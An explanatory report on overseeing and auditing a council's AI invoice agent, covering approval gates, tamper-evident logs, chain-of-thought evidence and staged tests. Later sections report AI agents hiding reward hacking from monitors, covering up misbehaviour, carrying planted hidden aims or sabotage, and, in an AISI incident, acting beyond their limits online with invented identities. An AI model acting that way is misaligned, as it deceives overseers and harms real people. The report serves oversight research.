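The EU's AI Act classifies systems more than individual decisions. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's provision on human oversight, applies to "high-risk" systems, which probably don't include the invoice agent. It requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and halt it with a stop button or similar control, but requiring a button doesn't determine who may use it. Oversight is particularly meant for risks that persist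 despite the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, record keeping and accuracy among those requirements.

Article 14 does require confirmation before action in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two competent people must separately verify the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

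All three leave the organisation to decide how large a loss justifies an approval gate.

### When approval is worth its cost

For purely financial decisions, a simple calculation helps. Let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and *k* the cost of a review. Approval pays for itself when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *k*

Suppose a £5,000 payment has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and the council would lose the full amount. The expected loss is £25, so a reviewer who catches 80% of errors saves £20 on average. If the review takes eight minutes of someone paid £30 an hour, it costs £4 and the council comes out £16 ahead. But if reviewers are tired and catch only 10% of errors, they save £2.50 and the council loses £1.50 per review. The council breaks even when reviewers catch 16% of errors.

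The same rule shows where to put the limit. If reviewers are alert and catch 80% of errors, approval is worthwhile for invoices above £1,000, so the council's £5,000 limit looks too high. If they are tired and catch only 10%, approval is worthwhile only above £8,000, and the limit looks too low.

Lowering the limit could tire the reviewers. Suppose staff review 2,000 invoices a month, averaging £20,000, and catch 80% of the errors. A limit of £1,000 would add 4,000 invoices, averaging £2,500. If the reviewers stayed alert, the council would gain £6 on each added invoice, or £24,000 a month. If the extra work halved their catch rate to 40%, the added reviews would gain it only £4,000 a month, and it would lose £80,000 a month to errors that its reviewers used to catch on the larger invoices.

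The council also needs evidence for the inputs. It can estimate *p* by checking a random sample of past payments, but only if it has kept records of them. It could estimate *d* by slipping invoices with known faults into the reviewers' queue. *L* should exclude any money the council expects to recover, and *k* should include the harm done by delay.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest published study of this kind, examined 998,481 tool calls (individual actions that agents take through software) made by customers' agents. It also examined Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, including a sample of 500,000 sessions. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval.

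New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user stops it. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

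The figures fit that interpretation but don't establish it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Users also interrupt for many reasons, including to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The figures don't show how many harmful actions went uninterrupted.

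Among customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that still amounts to roughly 8,000 actions in the sample. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of calls for more complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement may be lower. The study covers only one company's models and examines each customer action separately from the sequence it belonged to. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test an agent's output before releasing it, while someone checking an invoice may have no such test.

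Anthropic has also described *approval fatigue*, in which people who get constant requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of permission requests, but that could mean that most requests were harmless. In a more informative test, which used dangerous commands, testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's results. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89%.

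Anthropic published these results to support making automatic checking the default, and testers may be less careful than people guarding their own files. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier still misses 11%. He worries most about attackers who hide instructions in material an agent reads.

If the council's reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, a £4 review of a £5,000 payment would save £3.40. It would save £4.25 at the early catch rate and £1.25 at the late one. The council shouldn't adopt these numbers, because invoices differ from shell commands, but they make a catch rate of 10% look entirely possible.

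Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. People may read one request to approve a whole plan more carefully than fifty requests to approve its steps, but they may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds. IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers overrule an agent and how fast they respond. Reviewers may rarely overrule an agent because they are careless or because the agent is good, and planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would help to tell which.

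Telling reviewers about the problem is unlikely to be enough. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of that bias. The fall from 17% to 5% also supports this view. A reviewer who knows about automation bias can still become less careful after fifty requests in an afternoon.

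### Harms to rights

Suppose the invoice agent flags a builder for suspected fraud and the council stops giving it work. The council may lose nothing, because another builder takes the jobs. *L* would then be zero, and a review would never be worth its cost, however unfounded the suspicion.

The council could also count the builder's lost income, and for ordinary financial harm it should. But small firms would still get little protection. At the same error and catch rates as before, reviewing a £300 invoice is worth £1.20, even if a sole trader needs the money for rent. Some harms also have no obvious price. To put a figure on a false accusation, or on refusing someone because of their nationality, the council would have to decide how much money it would need to save to justify wronging that person. With enough invoices, the value of a few minutes saved on each would exceed almost any figure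 it chose.

The objection that every safeguard costs money, and that declining to price a right only hides that cost, has some merit. The exceptions to the EU's two-person rule show lawmakers making that kind of trade-off. Cost can reasonably affect how the council protects a supplier's right to a hearing, such as who reviews the case and how quickly, but it shouldn't decide whether the supplier gets one. The council should therefore require approval for any decision that could violate someone's rights, whatever the cost calculation shows, and use the calculation for the rest. Reviewers also need the time and authority to say no.

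The table below applies this to the invoice agent. Each treatment includes the ones before it, so a decision that needs prior approval also leaves a record and can be reviewed later.

| Decision | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the delivery note before the order, or after it | No record | The order of reading changes nothing for anyone |
| Look up a supplier's bank details | Record | Harmless in itself, but an investigator may need to trace a leak |
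| Ask a supplier for a missing order number | Record | The email is irreversible, but the harm is small |
| Pay a correct invoice of £5,000 or less | Later review of a random sample | Approving some 8,000 payments a month would tire the reviewers |
| Refuse an invoice or hold it back | Later review within days | Staff can reverse it, but a small firm may not be able to wait |
| Save a note about a supplier in memory | Later review | The note may affect how the agent treats that supplier from then on |
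| Pay an invoice of more than £5,000, in one payment or several | Prior approval | The possible loss is large, and splitting the payment doesn't reduce it |
| Change the bank account to which a supplier's money goes | Prior approval | A fraudster could divert every later payment |
| Accuse a supplier of fraud or remove it from the register | Prior approval, whatever the amount | It has legal effect and affects the supplier's rights |
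| Use a new permission or pass work to another agent | Prior approval | It widens what can go wrong later |
| Grant early payment to a supplier in a flooded town | Prior approval | The council wrote its rules for ordinary cases |

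## Do an agent's records show what it did?

Under the council's scheme, nearly every decision the invoice agent makes leaves a record, but an auditor may be unable to use that record. A log might record that the agent paid £4,800 on 3 March, but not which account received the money or whether someone edited the entry in April.

Nian and colleagues distinguish three easily confused ideas. *Accountability* is the goal, and means that someone can determine whether the system complied with a policy and who was responsible. *Auditability* means that the system produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. *Auditing* is reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence. They claim that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. An organisation has to start keeping records before an incident happens, because the auditor will have only the evidence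 that survives from the time.

### Five conditions for a verdict

The five parts of their verdict on an action each depend on a different property of the record.

*Action recoverability* is how well the log shows what happened. It has two measures, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the average share of necessary fields recorded for those logged actions. Suppose the agent makes 8,000 small payments in a month and the log contains 7,840 of them, or 98%. To reconstruct a payment, an auditor needs the invoice number, supplier, amount, time and receiving account. If the log stores only the invoice number, amount and time, it scores 60% on the second measure, and the auditor can't distinguish a payment to a fraudster's account from a correct one.

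*Lifecycle coverage* measures how much of an action's context the log records, as the percentage of the run's phases it covers. Suppose the agent splits a £9,000 invoice into two payments only after the bank interface has blocked the full amount for lack of approval. The run has three phases: the check, the blocked attempt and the retry. If the log stores only the check and two payments, with nothing to mark them as a retry, it covers one phase of the three. Nian and colleagues also count the steps in the missing phases (three here), because a gap of one step and a gap of a thousand can give the same percentage. They leave open how an auditor could tell whether a phase missing from the log never happened or the system failed to record it. Markers at the start and end of each phase might settle this.

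*Policy checkability* means that the record contains enough to decide whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues restrict this to *structural* rules, which a program can check, such as "no payment above £5,000 without prior approval". They exclude rules that need interpretation, such as a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer. This also excludes "treat small suppliers fairly" until the council replaces it with a rule a program can check, such as a limit on the difference in wrongful refusal rates.

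*Responsibility attribution* means tracing an action from the component that carried it out back to whoever started it. The invoice agent might ask a second agent for a supplier's bank details, and the second agent might use another company's tool that returns an old account number. If the log records only the invoice agent, the council may spend money replacing a model that made no mistake. The council is still responsible to the supplier, but it needs a record of the full chain to know what to fix.

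The last condition, *evidence integrity*, concerns whether someone could have altered the record unnoticed. The other four conditions depend on it.

Nian and colleagues call an agent's run auditable when it meets thresholds on seven measures of these properties. They acknowledge they can't yet say what the thresholds should be, so a company could choose easy ones and declare its agent auditable.

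### One missing field

The paper's most useful result is that a structural rule is undecidable if a field it requires is missing from every record that could be relevant to it, however many events the system logs.

For the council's rule on large payments, the fields needed are

*F* = {invoice number, amount, time of payment, approver, time of approval}

Suppose that all the council's logs together contain

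*R* = {invoice number, supplier, amount, receiving account, time of payment}

An auditor can tell whether the agent followed the rule only if everything in *F* is also in *R*. The approver and the time of approval are in *F* but not in *R*. If the agent pays 2,000 large invoices a month, a year's log contains 24,000 such payments, and the auditor can't tell whether anyone approved any of them. Logging every message between the agent and the bank would make the log larger, but it still wouldn't show who approved a payment or when.

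The auditor should check every relevant record for approvals, since officers may have given them by email. The auditor can match any such emails to payments by invoice number. If no record shows whether officers approved the payments, the auditor shouldn't treat the missing approvals as violations. They also shouldn't assume that officers approved the payments because the bank interface requires it, since that would rely on the safeguard they are supposed to check.

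A log with all the right fields can still mislead, for example if the software fills in the same officer's name by default.

Nian and colleagues score a record by the share of an organisation's rules for which an auditor can tell from the record whether the rule was followed. Suppose the council also requires approval before a change of bank account, a delivery note before any payment, and a review of every refusal within three days. With no approval data, the auditor can't check two of the four rules, so the score is 50%. Storing who approved what, and when, would raise it to 100%, provided the log already covers delivery notes and reviews. This is a small change for the council's software supplier, but it has to be in place before the payments the auditor will examine are made.

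### How feasible are better records?

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results, all obtained with tools they developed themselves.

They used the first tool, Agent Audit, to scan the source code of six well-known open-source agent projects. It produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. These security weaknesses are only indirect evidence about auditability. The argument linking the two is that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible.

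The 617 findings are also not confirmed faults, and only 134 of them were in the highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, automated sorting marked 615 of its 680 raw findings as likely false positives. Most of those 615 flagged privileges that OpenClaw grants on purpose. The two scans differ too much to apply the same rate to both.

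The second tool, Aegis, addresses the objection that thorough records would slow agents down. It intercepts each tool call before the call takes effect, checks it against the organisation's rules, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a tamper-evident record of the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Hardly anyone would notice this, because a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

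Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set. That result doesn't show how well it would block attackers who adapt to it. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would flag about 96 of the council's 8,000 small payments each month. The staff time spent on these payments would probably cost the council more than the delay.

The third set of results concerns missing logs. Agents' outputs often end up in emails or reports that no longer show which agent wrote what. *Implicit execution tracing* plants a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the key can later estimate which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82–87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the correct agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution accuracy was only 21.5–24.5%, compared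 with at most 4.2% for rival methods. An auditor could use this to decide where to look next, but it would be a poor basis for assigning blame.

The tracing also has to be in place before the logs disappear, and it can't repair an altered record. No method can recover a field that left no trace anywhere. Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed agent, so the evidence for the separate parts of their framework is stronger than the evidence for the framework as a whole.

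### Protecting the record from changes

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of integrity. The last column applies them to the council's log.

| Level | Protection | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0: None | Nothing reveals a change | An official changes "refused" to "on hold" before the audit |
| 1: Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | Someone alters the text inside an entry |
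| 2: Hash-chained | Each entry is linked to the one before it by a digital fingerprint | Someone who controls the whole log rewrites it from the altered entry onwards |
| 3: Signed | Outsiders can verify the entries without trusting the council's system | Someone who holds the signing key signs a false entry |

The fingerprint, or *hash*, is a short code that a program calculates from an entry's contents. Changing even one digit of a payment produces a different code. Each new entry includes the code of the one before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the code stored in the next. Someone could hide a change by recalculating all the later codes. To detect this, the council could send the latest code to an outside body every evening. If someone then rewrote March's entries, the new codes would differ from those the outside body holds.

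Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend this kind of outside witness, but note that it doesn't stop the company that runs the agent from inventing an entry before committing it to the log. They therefore propose running the agent in protected hardware that certifies which code produced each record. This certification doesn't prove that the code behaved properly.

Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any tamper-evident records. Signing an old log doesn't help much, because the signature can't show whether anyone changed the log before it was signed.

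The agent itself may have reason to hide what it did. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It recommended treating the tools that record agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure. At a minimum, the council's invoice agent shouldn't be able to edit its own log or the record of changes to its memory. In the OpenClaw scan, Nian and colleagues found an add-on that instructed the agent to modify a file influencing its long-term behaviour.

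### A genuine record can still be incomplete

A record can be protected against tampering and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a program that stops reading a file at a size limit and calculates a correct fingerprint of what it has read. The council could sign that record and have an outsider witness it, and the record would pass every integrity test even though it covers only the first part of the file.

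Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a company that provides verification infrastructure, took measurements from the company's register of 3,413 public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because its tool might have read them only in part. For 74 of these, the tool stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. The register also contained 298 pages whose contents had changed between readings. A check that compared only length would have missed 294 of these changes because the number of bytes stayed the same.

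These proportions come from web pages rather than agent logs, and the company was measuring its own system, so they are weak evidence of how often agents' records are incomplete. The 82 addresses do show that partial readings happen in practice and that stronger signatures wouldn't reveal them. The 294 pages illustrate a slightly different problem, which is that a check can measure the wrong thing. For example, an auditor could confirm that the council's log still has 30,000 entries without checking whether they are the same entries.

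Ghanem and Al-Bander's remedy is to attach a declaration of scope to every record that a conclusion depends on. For three months of the invoice agent's log, it might read:

> *The export ran to completion. It covers all 30,000 invoices the agent handled from 1 March to 31 May, except 210 from the night of 3 April, when the logging server was down.*

If a record has no such declaration, the auditor may draw conclusions only about what the record covers, however well protected it is. The audit report should also state what share of the important records had a declaration. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep this separate from their grade for integrity because a complete record can be forged and a partial one can be genuine.

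A declaration can be false, so the auditor needs something to compare it with. Bank statements would show payments missing from the log, but not invoices the agent refused. If the export contained only payments, every entry could match a bank statement even if the agent had refused correct invoices. The auditor could find those invoices only by asking a sample of suppliers what they had sent.

### Chain of thought as evidence

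A complete log of an agent's actions may not show why it took them. Suppose the log shows that the agent held a small builder's invoice for three weeks. The agent may have been waiting for a delivery note, or it may have put the builder last because of a note in its memory about past mistakes. Only the second explanation raises a question of fairness. The agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts, may show which explanation is right.

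There is good evidence that an agent's chain of thought helps show what it did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, describes tests in which a second model answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had changed Astra's answer. The second model saw either Astra's actions and final answers, its chain of thought, or both. It did substantially better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and final answers.

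However, a model's stated reasoning is not a transcript of the computation behind its decision. The usual test of *faithfulness*, or how well the stated reasoning reflects the real causes of an answer, also uses planted hints. If a hint changes the model's answer but the model never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a real cause. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) suggests that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A model can also seem faithful while omitting key factors.

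The results for agents are similarly mixed. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool may be justifications after the fact. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act, found that the content of a model's reasoning had a modest but reliable effect on what the model did. It also warns that a common test exaggerates this effect. In that test, researchers disrupt the reasoning and count how often the action changes, but disrupting the format alone can change the action.

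Measurement also affects the answer to a simpler question, whether agents do what they say they will. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that the apparent rate of mismatch varied tenfold depending on how researchers extracted the decision from the text. A crude search for the last matching phrase gave a very different rate from an explicit label in which the agent stated its decision. The agents generally carried out their stated decisions, but they drew wrong conclusions from their own reasoning before that. The invoice agent, for example, might note that an order and a delivery note match and then decide to refuse the invoice. An auditor should therefore have the agent state its decision in a fixed field, then check separately whether that decision follows from the reasoning and whether the action follows from the decision.

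Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful as evidence of what it did. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model monitored another's chain of thought for *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in the training objective instead of doing the task as intended. Under too much training pressure, the monitored model learned to keep cheating while hiding its intent. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developer has penalised the model for what it writes in its reasoning. If so, the absence of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence that the model behaved well.

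Evidence from chains of thought may already be getting scarcer. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra's chain of thought was less informative than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less and more often wrote little or nothing. The gap narrowed in comparisons of texts of similar length, but Astra remained harder to read in two of the tests. Planted information shifted its answers, but it wrote what looked like a rationale independent of that information.

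Astra's actions and final answers, by contrast, scored as more revealing than the earlier model's. In some tests the improvement was real because its answers more often acknowledged the planted information. In others, OpenAI attributed the higher score to errors by the monitoring model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

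Future models may write even less that people can read. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses a design called a looped Transformer. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

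For now, an auditor can treat the text much like a witness statement. If the agent wrote that it was putting the builder last because small firms complain less, the council would have a serious case to investigate, but the council would learn little from finding no such statement.

### How much to keep

A full record of the invoice agent's work would contain sole traders' home addresses and bank details. Invoices for home care might name the people receiving it. The agent's chain of thought could also contain guesses about whether a supplier is honest or close to bankruptcy, which the council would never have put in writing.

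Nian and colleagues accept that detailed records can conflict with *data minimisation*, the principle in European privacy law that organisations should handle only the personal data they need. They suggest redaction, encryption and selective recording, but haven't established which would leave enough detail for an audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that stronger evidence means keeping more records for longer, and would reserve tamper protection for the records a conclusion depends on.

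Australia's Digital Transformation Agency leaves much of the choice about what to record to individual agencies. Its technical standard for government AI requires "end-to-end auditability" and suggests logging the system's version and any changes to it, including who made them, under what authority and why. But it lets agencies switch the capture of inputs and outputs on or off. An agency that switched it off could show who had changed its AI agent, but perhaps not what the agent had done to a particular supplier.

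Tamper protection also makes deletion harder, because removing an entry breaks the chain of fingerprints. The council could store personal details separately and put only their fingerprint in the chain, so that it could delete the details without disturbing the log. But after it deleted a supplier's account number, auditors could no longer use the log to check where the money went.

The council can use the result about missing fields to decide what to keep. It can list its rules, work out which fields each one needs and discard the rest. Its approval rule needs an officer's name and a time, but not a supplier's home address. This works only for rules already written. If the council had left out suppliers' size because no rule mentioned it, nobody could later have found the gap between small and large suppliers' payment rates.

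A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full record for a limited period, let only a few people read it, and then cut it down to the fields the rules need. The period has to be long enough for complaints to arrive. A supplier who expects to wait 30 days to be paid may not ask about a missing payment until the second month, so a council that trimmed its logs after four weeks would often discard the evidence before anyone knew to look for it.

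## What do staged tests show about how an agent will behave later?

The council's log covers only situations that have already come up. If no manager has ever pressed the invoice agent to pay a disputed bill, even a perfect record can't show what the agent would do. An auditor can find out with a *staged test*, by building the situation, running the agent in it and recording what it does. Working out what the result implies for real invoices is harder.

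### Building a test

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the agent pays incorrect invoices under pressure. The auditor gives it a builder's invoice for £4,900 and a delivery note showing that only half the materials arrived. The agent also gets imitation tools: a bank interface that moves no money, a copy of the supplier register and an email account. To apply pressure, the auditor adds an email in which a head of department writes that the builder will be bankrupt by Friday, so the agent should pay now and sort out the paperwork later.

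The auditor also runs the scenario without the email. If the agent pays just as often, the fault lies in its checking, not its response to pressure. The auditor repeats both versions many times because a language model can respond differently to identical inputs.

A program can check whether the agent sent the £4,900, but it is harder to score whether the agent's reply to the head of department was honest. People can judge honesty but read slowly, so testers often use another language model as the judge and check a sample of its scores by hand.

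Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates most of this work, in October 2025. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes three roles, each played by a language model. The *auditor* receives a short "seed instruction", writes a scenario from it, plays the user and makes up the tool results. The *target* is the model under test, and the *judge* scores the finished transcript. The auditor can also rewind a conversation and try another approach. In the January version, described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), each target went through 181 seed instructions with each of two auditor models. Three judges each scored all 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 sets of scores per target.

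Anthropic warns that Petri scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Their absolute size depends on how many seed instructions give the target model an opportunity to misbehave, and that number is largely arbitrary. A score of 0.1 for deception therefore doesn't mean a model deceives people 10% of the time.

Petri 3.0 followed in May, when Anthropic also handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The new version lets testers adjust the auditor and the target separately, and incorporates Bloom, a tool for measuring how often a particular behaviour occurs.

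Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure it. Bloom starts from the tester's description of the behaviour, such as "pays an incorrect invoice when a manager insists". Models then work out what the description covers, write scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour, and run those scenarios by playing the user and the tools. A judge scores each run from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of runs that score at least 7.

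To test whether these scores are meaningful, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to adopt ten odd habits, one at a time, and compared them with the same models without the instruction. Bloom's scores distinguished the two for nine habits but not for self-promotion, which the uninstructed model showed just as much. The best judge's scores agreed well with human scores on 40 transcripts (a correlation of 0.86), although Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying its mistakes.

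The result can depend heavily on which model runs the scenarios. One of the odd habits was growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 played the user, the model with this habit scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model, but the gap was about six points when other models played the user. A failure rate from Bloom therefore depends on the whole test setup, and Gupta and colleagues advise publishing the configuration with it.

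*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes a related problem with Petri. Its auditor model invents new surroundings for each run, so repeated runs of a scenario are hard to compare. The council's auditor can avoid this by writing the invoice, delivery note and email once and reusing them.

### Finding an aim that a model hides

An agent might also pursue an aim it conceals from testers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted a secret aim in a model and asked four teams, who didn't know what the aim was, to investigate.

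The aim concerned *reward models*, programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues trained their model on made-up documents describing about 50 biases in these programs, such as giving higher scores to answers that end with a film recommendation. They then trained it to exploit these biases and to conceal this.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. But four teams are a small sample, and nobody can play the game again after learning the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same task to an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the investigator succeeded in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its early guesses, and running many copies and pooling their findings raised the figure to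 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had developed the investigator on this game.

The investigator relied on tools for searching the model's training data and examining its internal workings, which an auditor who could only talk to the model would not have had. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model and found that simple methods based only on its outputs failed. The model often revealed its aim before they trained it to resist questioning, but almost never did afterwards, even when the questioner already knew it. One internal signal was active whenever the model exploited a bias, but the researchers didn't test whether investigators would have recognised what the signal meant.

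This is bad news for the council's auditor, since a council that rents a model from a developer can't normally provide its training data.

These experiments used only a few specially built models, so a method might have worked because of how a particular model was built. AuditBench has 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers varied both how they planted the behaviour and how they trained the model not to admit it. An AI investigator made 16 attempts to identify each model's behaviour with each set of tools, and an attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

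The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used another model to generate varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internals helped in some cases but never matched the best tool that used only its outputs. Giving the investigator a set of Petri transcripts lowered its success rate slightly, to 30.9%, partly because it followed leads from Petri instead of exploring for itself. On the models that were hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and most tools made the investigator less successful.

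One of the hidden behaviours shows how a staged test can miss a problem. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely noticed this through ordinary conversation. But when another tool had the model write users' messages as well as its own replies, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. In the same way, if the council's agent favoured one builder, a thousand test invoices from invented suppliers wouldn't reveal it.

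Every AuditBench model has something to find, and the investigator gets ten guesses. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is a hidden aim, and must avoid accusing a harmless agent. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a test closer to this situation. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 seed instructions. A human auditor then classified all five models correctly within a two-hour limit.

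Petri's summary and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had usually flagged the incriminating runs of the other two, but this evidence was lost when it averaged scores across thousands of transcripts, many of which showed unrelated misbehaviour. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring runs. Buyers of automated agent audits therefore have reason to ask who read the worst transcripts and to be wary of reports that contain only averages.

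The test was also fairly easy, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide and the human auditor does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. The researchers left concealed sabotage and saboteurs that can recognise a test for future work.

### How much 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the auditor runs the invoice agent 300 times and it never pays an incorrect invoice. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

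(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the council's 10,000 invoices a month, on the assumption that the test cases resemble them.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Invoices mishandled each month at that rate |
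|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, or 100 mishandled invoices a month if it handles 10,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one of the *n* runs fails, the bound rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, which is 1.6% for 300 runs.

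The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs came from 30 scenarios, each used ten times. Gupta and colleagues found that some scenarios almost always produce a behaviour and others almost never do. If every scenario were like that, the nine repeats of each would add nothing, and the auditor would effectively have 30 observations and a bound of 10%. In that case, writing new scenarios would be more useful than repeating old ones.

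Mistakes in scoring weaken the result further. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, finding none in 300 runs puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/(300 × 0.8), or 1.25%. False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails in 0.1% of 10,000 runs, and the judge catches all ten failures but also wrongly flags 1% of the good runs. Someone then has to read about 110 flagged runs to find the ten real failures. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a test of whether models would sabotage safety research. A model judge flagged some runs as sabotage, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm.

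### The UK's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body behind that case study, got a very different result in July 2026. It was comparing two simulated networks it uses to test how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

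Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. The 95% Wilson interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%, so even if the runs had been independent, the underlying rate could be roughly half or nearly twice the observed one.

The 8.2% is also an average over seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs and, going by AISI's figures, nine of the ten with unsanctioned actions, a rate of 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 35 runs and one of the ten, a rate of 3%. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, but by the rule of three their combined rate could still be as high as 7%. A larger share of Mythos runs would probably have raised the overall figure, even if each model had behaved the same way.

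The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. The calculated interval does not account for this dependence, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The test conditions were unusual too. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits. But agents also took unsanctioned action in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't specifically told the agents not to use the open internet in this way or deceive people.

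The 8.2% is therefore almost no guide to how often the same models would misbehave when paying invoices. The runs do show that such behaviour is possible without anyone asking for it. One well-documented case is enough to establish that, but no number of clean runs could have proved it impossible.

AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. If they thought it was fictional, their conduct might be weaker evidence of what they would do to people they knew were real.

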